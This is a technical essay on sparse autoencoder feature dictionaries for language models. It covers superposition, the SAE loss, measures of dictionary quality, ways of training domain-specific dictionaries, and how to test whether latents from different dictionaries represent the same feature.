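# Combining domain-specific feature dictionaries into one audit of a language model

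## What feature dictionaries are and why one model may need several

A feature dictionary lists the parts into which a researcher has broken down a neural network's internal state. Each entry gives a rule for when a part is present and the direction that part adds to the state. For language models, researchers usually make the dictionary by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network, on the model's internal numbers. The dictionary is meant to show what the model represents as it processes text, such as a particular city or an error in code. Every dictionary so far is incomplete, and each is most likely to miss whatever was rare in its training text. Someone inspecting a model may therefore use several dictionaries, such as a base dictionary trained on broad text and domain dictionaries trained on medical records or legal contracts.

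### Activations and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes an activation for every token, which is a vector often thousands of numbers long. Many SAE studies use activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the explanation on which most dictionary work rests, which is that the network represents each feature, some property of the input, as a direction in the space of activations. An activation is then a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows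 exponentially with n. If few features are present at once, the network can use these extra directions with only a little interference between features, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

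A still smaller case comes from a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Take two on/off features and store them in a single number, the first minus the second. A positive value then means the first feature and a negative value means the second. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each turns up independently on 1% of tokens, that happens on one token in 10,000. (A purely linear readout does much worse here: it explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.)

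### The sparse autoencoder

In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance, so the SAE has to learn them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this for a transformer with a single layer. The following year Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. Their SAE works in two steps. For an activation x, the encoder gives each latent i a strength:

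$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent either fires with positive strength or stays silent. The decoder then adds up the directions of the latents that fired:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ make up the latent's firing rule, $d_i$ is the direction it adds, and c is a constant offset. Training adjusts all of these to lower the average, over a large number of tokens, of

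$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second penalizes latent activity, which pushes the SAE to reconstruct each activation from few latents, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty includes the factor $\|d_i\|$, the length of the direction, because training could otherwise shrink every strength and lengthen every direction to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Several later designs control sparsity differently (one keeps only the k largest latents on each token), but they keep the encoder, the decoder and the aim of sparse reconstruction.

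An invented example with three numbers instead of thousands shows the trade. Let x = (2.1, 1.9, 2.4). Latent A fires on text about kidneys and has direction (1, 0, 0); latent B fires on questions and has direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Let the encoder weights equal these directions, with biases of −0.1 for A and −0.06 for B. Then A fires at 2.1 − 0.1 = 2.0, and B at 1.14 + 1.92 − 0.06 = 3.0. With no offset, the reconstruction is

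$$2.0\,(1, 0, 0) + 3.0\,(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.0, 1.8, 2.4)$$

The residual, the part left over, is (0.1, 0.1, 0), and the squared error is 0.02. Both directions have length 1, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.5 and the total loss is 0.52. Another dictionary with one latent per coordinate would reconstruct x perfectly, but its strengths would sum to 6.4, giving a loss of 0.64. The two-latent reconstruction therefore has the lower loss, even though it is less accurate.

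None of this establishes that the model has a kidney feature. A latent is a unit of the SAE, and a feature is the property of the model's representation that the latent is meant to capture, though Templeton and colleagues use "feature" for both. The distinction matters when counting features. Shi and colleagues point to a caution in the release of Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

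### Three measures of a dictionary

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared distance of activations from their mean. L0, the sparsity measure, is the average number of latents that fire on a token. All three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained had an L0 below 300 and an explained variance of at least 65%. An inspector using one of them could therefore describe a typical activation with a few hundred latents out of millions, but would miss up to 35% of the variation.

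Loss recovered asks how much of the model's performance survives the substitution. The experimenter runs the model with $\hat{x}$ in place of x and records its prediction loss, meaning how badly it predicts the next token. A second run wipes out the activation altogether. The score is

$$\frac{L_{\text{wiped}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{wiped}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

so 100% means that the reconstruction does as well as the real activation. A lot hangs on what "wiped" means. Suppose the original loss is 2.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.3. If setting the activation to zero gives a loss of 10, the score is 96%. If the experimenter substitutes the average activation instead, and that gives a loss of 5, the same dictionary scores 90%. Published studies use both conventions, and Shi and colleagues warn against comparing scores across them.

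Improving explained variance may also do little for loss recovered, because a direction can vary a great deal and hardly affect the output. In one experiment that the survey describes, an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around a high-variance direction, though scrambling that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve both the model's output and its later activations used only two latents for the same cluster.

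### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries add new latents, but they can also split existing ones, which means that one latent in a smaller dictionary corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which had about a million latents. The 4-million-latent dictionary had two narrower latents in its place, and the 34-million-latent dictionary had eleven.

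Splitting can lower the loss even when there is nothing finer to find, so the eleven may or may not be a closer look at what the model represents. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

Absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some tokens it should cover because a more specific latent fires instead, is harder to spot. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied a dictionary for the small open model Gemma-2-2B and found a latent that fires on tokens starting with S but not on the token "short". Another latent, which responds to the word "short" in its various forms, fires on that token, and its direction contains a component of the "starts with S" direction. The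 model's ability to give the first letter of "short" depended on this second latent, but no longer did when the experimenters removed that component.

The sparsity penalty encourages the "starts with S" latent not to fire on "short". Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" each have length 1 and are at right angles. If separate latents represent them, each firing at strength 1, they add 2 to the penalty whenever "short" appears. A single latent pointing along the sum of the two directions adds only √2, about 1.41, and reconstructs the activation just as well. Other words are unaffected, because "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs they tested. They measured only first-letter features, and the rates depend on thresholds set by hand, so the numbers shouldn't be applied to other kinds of feature. But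 the mechanism needs only a general feature and a special case of it, so a "deception" latent could plausibly fail to fire on one particular kind of deception. An inspector who looked only at the texts on which that latent fires most strongly would not notice the failure.

### Why a broad dictionary misses rare features

The training loss is an average over tokens. A latent for something that appears once in a billion tokens can improve only one term in a billion, and its weights get a useful gradient only then. A latent for another variant of a common concept will usually lower the average more.

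The Claude 3 Sonnet study of 2024 shows how this plays out. To test whether a dictionary covered a concept, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a prompt naming it and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. The model then wrote explanations of those latents, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept. Asked directly, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of London's boroughs, and for many of them it could name tens of streets. The 34-million-latent dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. (This is the same dictionary that had eleven for San Francisco.)

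They then took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and compared how often each name appeared in training text with whether a dictionary had a latent for it. In all three dictionaries, a concept had roughly an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of *live* latents, those that fired at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead by that standard, which left about 12 million live ones and put the even-chance frequency near one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

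Two proportionalities from the study give a rough estimate of the compute needed to build that dictionary. Training compute grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps, and the data needed to learn N features plausibly grows in proportion to N. A billion live latents is about 83 times 12 million, so if the dead share stayed the same, training would take 83 squared, or nearly seven thousand, times as much compute. Better training methods have since cut the share of dead latents, which lowers the estimate, but compute would still grow with the square of the number of features.

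SAEs also learn rare features less well in other settings. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that an SAE on an image model learned no dedicated latent for birds with purple underparts, which appeared in very few of the photographs. The survey by Shi and colleagues finds that on artificial data, where experimenters know the true features, SAEs recover frequently firing features better than rare ones.

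However, a missing latent may not mean that the dictionary has missed one of the model's features. The reconstruction may still carry the information through a combination of other latents. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questions the assumption that a network stores each thing it knows as an explicit item. Inferring that a model has a feature for a borough because it can name the borough depends on that assumption. A network might instead make legal knight moves in chess through a collection of circuits and heuristics, with no direction that represents the rule. The essay also argues that widening a dictionary can fill it with combinations. If a model has six features, for three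 colours and three shapes, a wide enough SAE may list nine coloured shapes. The 60% figure therefore shows that the dictionary lacks entries an inspector would look for, but it is much less certain how many of the model's features are missing.

Domain dictionaries aim to capture rare features without needing a billion latents. If a medical term appears once in a billion tokens of general text but once in 100,000 tokens of clinical notes, the rule above suggests that an SAE trained on the notes would need about 100,000 live latents to give the term an even chance of getting its own feature. This assumes that the chance depends on the term's frequency in the *SAE's* training text. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether this is true, because their SAEs were trained on nearly the same mixture of text as the model. How often the model itself saw a concept might matter just as much. The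 next section covers experiments in which domain training did find features that broad dictionaries lack.

### The hope behind an inventory

A complete list of a model's features might help establish the kind of claim that safety calls for, such as that the model will never lie (Olah, 2023, *Interpretability Dreams*). Ordinary testing can't establish such a claim because it measures averages over some set of inputs. With a complete list, an inspector could go through every feature and perhaps say something about everything the model might do, though Olah called this idea vague and highly speculative. The inspector could not simply check that the list has no feature for lying, since a model that understands people needs some representation of lying. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. The inspector would therefore have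 to examine what the features do in the model's computation, across the full list.

Support for decomposing models completely has weakened. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long had this aim but has moved substantially towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Some work also starts from neurons instead of SAEs. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the unreadable neurons that led the field to SAEs. A companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, finds that neurons in language models are sparse and can be described concisely. If that holds up, listing a model's features would be much easier, because the architecture fixes the number of neurons. Practical results are mixed so far. Shone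 and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search does, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Anyone who works with feature dictionaries will realistically have several partial ones, which overlap to an unknown degree. They split and absorb features in different places, and two can differ merely because training started from different random numbers. Each dictionary supports claims about its own latents on its own kind of text, whereas Olah's "never" is a claim about the model on any text. Can partial dictionaries be combined to support a claim about the model?

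## Training domain dictionaries so that they can be joined later

How hard it is to join two dictionaries depends partly on choices researchers make before training them. There are four common ways to get a domain dictionary: train one from scratch on the domain's text, fine-tune a base dictionary (train it further on that text), train a second dictionary on whatever the base dictionary fails to reconstruct, or add domain text to a broad training mixture. Most studies compare how well these methods describe the domain. Joining also requires the latents of different dictionaries to be comparable, and a method that describes the domain well can do badly at this.

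### Training from scratch on domain text

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) applied the simplest method to medicine. They collected about 195,000 clinical questions with their answers, roughly 50 million tokens, and trained SAEs on the layer-20 activations of Google's Gemma-2 models. For the 9-billion-parameter model, they used seven widths, from $2^{14}$ latents (16,384) to $2^{20}$ (about a million), and target L0 values from 20 to about 650. They compared these SAEs with Gemma Scope's, which were trained on broad text.

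On medical text, the new dictionaries explained about 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope's at every sparsity tested. Loss recovered was also higher, and less of the remaining error was linearly predictable from the activation. The latents were more specific to medicine. O'Neill and colleagues list examples such as latents for taste sensations, infectious mononucleosis and the catalase test, which distinguishes bacterial species. Their examples from Gemma Scope include latents for the word "often", forms of "get" and the articles "a" and "an".

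Their automated scoring measured how well a language model's description of each latent predicted where the latent fires. The medical dictionary did better, but the test covered at most 1,000 latents, each with at least 250 activating examples. This excluded the rarest latents, which matter most here.

### Does the medical dictionary contain every medical feature?

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that domain dictionaries of reasonable size can "truly learn all required features for said domain". Their results don't establish this.

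Some of the gain comes from the choice of comparison, since Gemma Scope was trained on broad text and the test used medical text. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two otherwise identical dictionaries for one small chat model, one on broad text and one on chat logs, and each did better on its own kind of text. A medical dictionary should therefore beat a broad one on medical questions even if both miss a great deal. A broad dictionary fine-tuned on the same questions would have been a more informative control. Training also used 49 million of the roughly 50 million tokens, which leaves little unseen text for a test, and O'Neill and colleagues describe no held-out set.

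A bigger problem is that good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary's list of features is complete. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of web text and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. At 50 million tokens, about the budget of the medical study, reconstruction was very close to the reference. But only 29% of the latents in one popular SAE design had a strict match in the reference, up from 2% at 5 million tokens. An older design reached 47%. A strict match requires a cosine above 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the decoder directions, with the same reference latent matched on both.

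Dropping the 0.7 threshold raises the figure from 29% to 83%, but the test is then too loose. One pair that passed joined a latent for cancer and other medical topics to a latent for mathematical expressions and code.

These percentages may not carry over to medicine. Features learned from a narrow domain could stabilize sooner than those learned from web text, and some mismatch would appear between any two training runs. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the data grow, a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that the loss has a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents, and that training finds it. Nobody has shown that either assumption holds for the medical dictionaries.

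About 183,000 of the 195,000 questions used to represent the "said domain", or 94%, come from a single dataset of medical entrance exams. A dictionary trained on them has had little chance to learn what the model represents when it reads a discharge letter. O'Neill and colleagues also propose training on two billion medical tokens to get finer features, which is hard to reconcile with the dictionary already having all of them. The study supports the more modest claim that, at a given width, training on medical exam questions gives a better description of the model's activations on such questions, with more latents for medical concepts.

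Training from scratch has another drawback for anyone who wants to join the results. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports experiments on artificial data in which SAEs mixed correlated features into one another's latents. When two features tended to occur together, the latent for one picked up a component of the other's direction, and without correlation there was no mixing. Narrow text probably has more such correlations, and they differ between domains. Suppose the model has one direction for negation. In clinical notes negation keeps company with symptoms ("denies chest pain"), and in contracts with obligations. If the medical latent points along negation plus half a unit of "symptom", and the legal latent along negation plus half a unit of "obligation", with all three directions at right angles and of length 1, then the cosine between the latents is

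$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1.25}\,\sqrt{1.25}} = 0.8$$

At full-strength mixing, it falls to 0.5, and the two latents would look like different features even though the model has only one.

### Fine-tuning a base dictionary

When every domain dictionary is fine-tuned from the same base dictionary, latent 4,000 in the medical dictionary and latent 4,000 in the legal one start out identical, so an inspector can compare them without searching for a match. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used this property to track how latents changed when they fine-tuned one base dictionary on new text, on a modified model, or on both. Some latents turned far from their original direction, so two latents with the same number may no longer mean the same thing, and the inspector still has to check each pair.

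Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, developed an early version of the recipe for domains in which text is scarce. They started from a small seed set, such as 9,200 tokens of physics papers, and searched a large web corpus for similar text. They then fine-tuned a general dictionary for the model Gemma-2b on the resulting 13.9 million tokens. Dense retrieval, which searches by meaning by comparing numerical representations of the texts, worked better than keyword search. The keyword version did reasonably well on physics papers but much worse on physics questions written as instructions. Repeated passes over the seed set also improved results on text like the seed but worsened them elsewhere.

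The control in this study was the same base dictionary fine-tuned on the whole web corpus, which made it a fairer comparison than Gemma Scope was for medicine. To see which dictionary covered rare concepts, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promotes in the model's output, then counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The specialised dictionary covered many more of the rare tokens, often ones specific to physics. A token is only a rough stand-in for a concept, but this is reasonable evidence that domain training finds features that further training on broad text does not.

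They also tried replacing the average in the training loss with a tilted loss, which gives extra weight to whatever the dictionary reconstructs worst. For N examples with losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$ and a tilt t, it is

$$\frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

For two tokens with losses 1 and 3, the average loss is 2. The tilted loss is about 2.43 with t = 1 and about 2.93 with t = 10, and it approaches the larger loss, 3, as t grows. Dictionaries trained with the tilted loss covered more rare tokens, and descriptions of their latents better predicted when the latents fired. But the latents also fired more broadly, which Muhamed and colleagues describe as giving up some fine control for wider coverage. Joining a tilted dictionary to an ordinary one would probably be awkward, since one broad latent may correspond to parts of several narrow ones.

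Their practical test used a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a biography. The training set held only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. On a balanced test set, its accuracy for the worst-served group was 24.4%. Removing gender-related latents raised this to 76.0% with a general dictionary and 88.5% with a specialised one. When they retrained the classifier after the removal, the gap nearly vanished, with 89.0% for the general dictionary and 89.5% for the specialised one. They also chose which latents to remove using the balanced set, which has labels that someone facing this problem would normally lack. The gap stayed large after retraining when they first cut the general dictionary to an eighth of its width. The cut-down version then scored 57.1% and its specialised counterpart 88.5%.

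Longer fine-tuning causes a different problem. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a dictionary for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B on a billion tokens from each of three domains. Before fine-tuning, the dictionary explained 71.9% of the variance on general text.

| Domain | Base dictionary on domain text | Fine-tuned dictionary on domain text | Fine-tuned dictionary on general text |
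| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.850 | 0.515 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.837 | 0.448 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.829 | 0.517 |

The gain on UN debates is about as large as the one in the medical study, so a gain of that size isn't evidence that a dictionary is close to complete. The last column matters more for joining dictionaries, because it shows that latents that used to describe general text now describe it badly. Three domain dictionaries that started from the same dictionary have presumably each changed in different ways.

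A fine-tuned dictionary can leave useful information spread across many latents, even on its own domain. In a 2025 update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether latents could detect harmful requests in the presence of jailbreaks. Fine-tuning on chat data helped, but it closed only about half of the gap to a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations.

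### Training a second dictionary on the residual

The third recipe leaves the base dictionary unchanged and trains a second dictionary on domain text to predict the residual, which is the part of the activation that the base dictionary fails to reconstruct. The second dictionary's encoder takes the original activation as input, not the residual. In the previous section's worked example, the residual was (0.1, 0.1, 0). A single new latent with direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), firing at 0.14, would supply it.

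In 2024 a researcher posted an informal comparison of this recipe with the previous two on an online forum. The experiments used Gemma 2B and textbook collections of one to ten million tokens, each on one school or college subject. Fine-tuning and training from scratch scored slightly higher on loss recovered than the residual recipe. The residual recipe's latents fired least often on ordinary web text, and their directions least resembled those in the base dictionary. Two people then scored 100 latents each from the residual and from-scratch dictionaries for mathematics, without knowing which dictionary each latent came from, and the residual latents were rated more specific to the subject. Results for biology were similar.

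Fine-tuning looked much worse here than it did for Muhamed and colleagues. The fine-tuned latents had hardly moved, and the texts that activated them most strongly had not changed. The researcher concluded that fine-tuning had made every latent slightly more about physics without adding any physics latents. The amount of training may explain part of the spread in these results, because a few million tokens leave the old latents nearly in place, while the billion tokens that Koriagin and colleagues used overwrite them. But the models and tests also differed, so this is a guess.

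The residual recipe is attractive for joining because every domain shares the base dictionary exactly, so duplicates can arise only among the additions. Koriagin and colleagues found that a residual dictionary could raise explained variance on UN debates to 0.774 and leave general text at 0.719. But residual dictionaries trained on fewer than 100 million tokens cut explained variance on general text by up to 31%, because poorly formed latents fired where they added nothing useful. Many domains that matter for safety don't have 100 million tokens of text. The forum experiments used at most 10 million and did not test for this damage.

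The additions also depend on the base dictionary. If the base captures 70% of a feature, the second dictionary may learn a latent for the other 30% that means little by itself. If someone later replaces the base, the residuals change and the additions no longer fit them.

### Mixing domain text into broad text

The last recipe adds domain text to the dictionary's training mixture, so at first there is nothing to join. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes an attempt to find latents about biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet. Even the 34-million-latent dictionary had few, and the most relevant ones concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. After the team added synthetic text on the subject to the training mixture, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts fired on discussions of modifying pathogens,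 and another important one concerned the dispersal of viral particles. Anthropic presented this result as preliminary and did not report how many new latents there were. Kissane and colleagues cite a follow-up in which classifiers for harmful biology prompts worked better with latents from the dictionary trained on the mixture.

Mixing keeps domain and general features in one dictionary, where they compete for latents during training, but it dilutes the domain text. The medical term from the previous section appears once in 100,000 tokens of clinical notes. If the notes make up 1% of the mixture and the term is absent from the rest, it appears once in 10 million tokens. By the frequency rule of Templeton and colleagues, the dictionary would need about 10 million live latents to represent it, instead of 100,000. Each new domain also requires another broad training run, which produces another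 dictionary to compare with the last.

Mixing makes sense if the inspector knows in advance that the list of domains is short and final. If domains will arrive one at a time, a shared base with residual additions looks like the best starting point, provided each domain has enough text.

### What to settle before training

The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) records the model version, activation site and data for the studies it covers. Dictionaries can be joined later only if several of these choices match, so recording them is not enough.

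1. Use one version of the model and one layer. Dictionaries often survive a change of version. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reports good transfer except on tokens with unusually large activations, and *DLM-Scope* (2026), on a model that generates text by filling in masked tokens, reports it everywhere but the deepest layer. Kissane and colleagues even found that the training text mattered more than the version for reconstructing the direction associated with refusing requests. But when both change, an inspector can't tell which one caused a difference. Bricken and colleagues saw this when they changed only the text and kept the model fixed: many latents still looked as if the model had acquired a new behaviour. Layers are a worse mismatch, because each one adds to the residual stream, and a cosine between latents from two layers mixes changes in the model with differences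 between dictionaries.

2. Scale the activations by one constant, and agree on the sparsity, width and number of training tokens. If all activations grow by a factor s, and the latents' strengths grow with them, the squared error grows by $s^2$ but the sparsity penalty only by s. The same λ then acts like λ/s. Templeton and colleagues scale activations so that their average squared length equals the number of coordinates, whereas O'Neill and colleagues scale it to 1. For activations with 2,500 coordinates these conventions differ by a factor of 50, so a λ of 5 under the first is a λ of 0.1 under the second. Scaling each domain by its own average causes a milder version of the same trouble, and firing strengths stop being comparable. The token budget matters too, as the rise from 2% to 29% in strict matches shows.

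3. Start from a common base dictionary. Without one, every domain dictionary has to learn punctuation, grammar and everyday words again, and the inspector has to match thousands of these latents before reaching anything specific to the domain. The drawback is that all of the dictionaries inherit the faults of the base. If a latent in the base fails to fire on some tokens because of absorption, its descendants may fail on the same tokens, and their agreement is no independent confirmation.

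4. Write down what each domain is. The definition should name the sources, the format of the text, the rule for including a document and a portion to hold back for testing. Muhamed and colleagues warn that a poor seed set can leave out relevant concepts or pass on its biases, and in their classifier experiment the seed was five biographies. The way of sampling within a domain belongs in the definition as well. Ghosh and colleagues found that choosing activations for diversity rather than at random usually made latents easier to describe but worsened reconstruction. If there is no definition, nobody can tell whether a missing feature is a failure of the dictionary or simply lies outside its domain.

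5. Set aside texts that span domains, and run every dictionary on them. Medical negligence cases would do for medicine and law. If the medical dictionary only ever runs on medical text and the legal one on legal text, there are no tokens on which to see whether two latents fire together. The inspector then has only the directions to go on, and as the negation example shows, these can differ even when the feature is the same.

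6. Train at least two seeds for each domain. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the latents in one large dictionary reappeared when they changed nothing but the seed. Suppose that a medical and a legal dictionary share 25% of their latents. With one seed each, this looks like a large difference between medicine and law. If two medical dictionaries share only 30% with each other, most of the mismatch would have been there anyway.

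## Deciding whether two latents are the same feature

Suppose a medical dictionary and a legal dictionary of the same model each have a latent that fires on negation. Anyone merging the dictionaries has to decide whether to keep one latent or both. Combining latents that do different things loses information, while keeping duplicates counts one feature twice. Researchers use four tests, which compare the directions the latents add, the tokens they fire on, the effects of removing them, and their written explanations.

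### Four measures of similarity

Decoder cosine is the cheapest. For latents j and k, which add the directions $d_j$ and $d_k$, it is

$$c = \frac{d_j \cdot d_k}{\|d_j\|\,\|d_k\|}$$

The calculation needs only the two sets of weights, so it doesn't require running the model on any text. Pairing up whole dictionaries takes longer. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each of 65,536 latents exactly one partner by finding the pairing with the highest total cosine, which took a few hours on a multi-core processor.

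Co-activation measures how far two latents fire on the same tokens with proportional strength. If $f_j$ and $f_k$ are their strengths and E is the average over the tokens of some corpus, it is

$$\rho = \frac{E[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{E[f_j^2]\;E[f_k^2]}}$$

The cosine similarity between two latents' activations across a corpus is 0 when the latents never fire together and 1 when one latent's activation is always the same multiple of the other's. Computing it requires running the model on the corpus, but only up to the layer that the dictionaries describe. A single pass covers every pair of latents because each token's products are added to running totals. If 100 latents in each dictionary fire on a token, that token adds 10,000 products.

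Causal similarity compares what happens to the model's output when an experimenter removes each latent. Let G stand for the later layers, which turn the activation x into an output. Removing latent j changes the output by

$$e_j(x) = G\big(x - f_j(x)\,d_j\big) - G(x)$$

and the similarity of two such changes is

$$s = \frac{E[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{E\|e_j\|^2\;E\|e_k\|^2}}$$

The later layers have to run again for every latent on every text. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) timed a comparison of this kind halfway through a twelve-layer vision model. It took 1.08 seconds per pair, about a hundred times as long as comparing what the two latents add at the layer itself. With only one later layer to run, it took 0.14 seconds.

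The last measure compares explanations. A language model reads texts on which a latent fires and writes a description, $T_j$. Song and colleagues then had a language model rate the similarity of two descriptions from 1 to 10. *SAEExplainer* (2026) instead uses an embedding model φ, which turns each description into a vector, and takes the cosine:

$$t = \cos\big(\phi(T_j), \phi(T_k)\big)$$

Checking whether the descriptions are accurate adds more work. Paulo and Belrose tested each description on 100 passages where the latent fired and 100 where it didn't, which comes to about 13 million judgements for their two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each.

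### Same direction, different tokens

Decoder cosine and co-activation place no limits on each other. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved that either can be 1 while the other is 0, even when both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. Their proof splits a single direction between two latents, one that fires when the strength is at most 2 and one that fires when it is above 2. The first three formulas follow the paper's definitions.

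An invented example with two domains is closer to the problem of joining dictionaries. In the activations below, the first number marks medical text, the second legal text and the third negation.

| Token | Activation | Strength of "negation in medicine" | Strength of "negation in law" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical, plain | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Medical, negated | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Legal, plain | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
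| Legal, negated | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The latent "negation in medicine" fires with strength ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 1), and "negation in law" fires with strength ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1). Each adds its strength times (0, 0, 1) to the reconstruction. Suppose two dictionaries each contain both of these latents, plus one for medical text and one for legal text. Both dictionaries then reconstruct all four activations exactly.

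The latents "negation in medicine" from one dictionary and "negation in law" from the other have a decoder cosine of 1, but their co-activation is 0 because they never fire together. If they were merged because their directions match, and only the medical firing rule were kept, the merged dictionary would have no way to represent negation in legal text.

In the opposite case, two latents fire on exactly the same tokens but have different decoder directions. This would happen in a collection of leases where formal tone and contract law always appear together at equal strength, if one latent adds (1, 0) and the other adds (0, 1). Their co-activation is 1 and their decoder cosine is 0. Merging them would lose one of the two directions. Adding casual messages about contract law to the corpus would lower the co-activation but would not change the cosine.

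Real dictionaries don't reach these extremes, but the two measures can still rank them differently. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares SAE designs on the image model CLIP by how well their latents match across seeds. One design looks more reproducible than the ordinary ReLU design by direction, with an average decoder cosine between matched latents of 0.69 versus 0.53. But it looks less reproducible by firing, with a correlation between the matched latents' strengths of 0.28 versus 0.42.

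### When the later layers are linear

Causal similarity has a simple form if the later layers multiply the activation by a fixed matrix J and add a constant. Removing latent j then changes the output by $-f_j\,J d_j$, and Suvorikova and colleagues show that the similarity splits into two factors:

$$s = \rho \cdot \cos(J d_j,\, J d_k)$$

The first factor is co-activation, and the second is the cosine between the two directions *after* the later layers have transformed them. This cosine can be very different from the decoder cosine. Let u and v be directions of length 1 at right angles, and suppose one latent points along u + 0.1v and the other along u − 0.1v. Their decoder cosine is 0.98. If the later layers respond only to v, the latents push the output in opposite directions, and a pair with a co-activation of 0.9 has a causal similarity of −0.9. Two latents at right angles can also have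 identical effects, if the output depends only on the sum of the coordinates along their directions.

Causal similarity can't exceed co-activation, so the formula always gives 0 to latents that never fire together, which is awkward for domain dictionaries. The two negation latents in the table score 0, even though removing either one has the same effect on the output wherever it fires. An inspector could measure the second factor alone by adding each direction to the same set of activations and comparing the results. But that would test only the directions, not the firing rules.

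Because the later layers of a language model are not linear, Suvorikova and colleagues use a weighted form of co-activation to extend the upper limit to matrices that vary with the input. This covers only the first-order effect, the change predicted from the slope of the later layers, and removing a whole latent can be too large a change for that prediction to be accurate. They give the example G(x) = x + Kx³ at x = 0, with a latent of strength 1. The slope there is 1, so the first-order estimate of the change is −1, but the true change is −1 − K, and K can be arbitrarily large. The factorisation is a good guide to why the measures disagree, but an inspector has to remove the latents and measure the effects to find their causal similarity.

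### Removing a latent and its match

Li did this for two vision encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into vectors for its patches and refine them over twelve layers. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs that differed only in seed and sampled 128 latents from each. Li then matched each sampled latent to one latent in each of the other four SAEs, using the one-to-one pairing with the highest total decoder cosine, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

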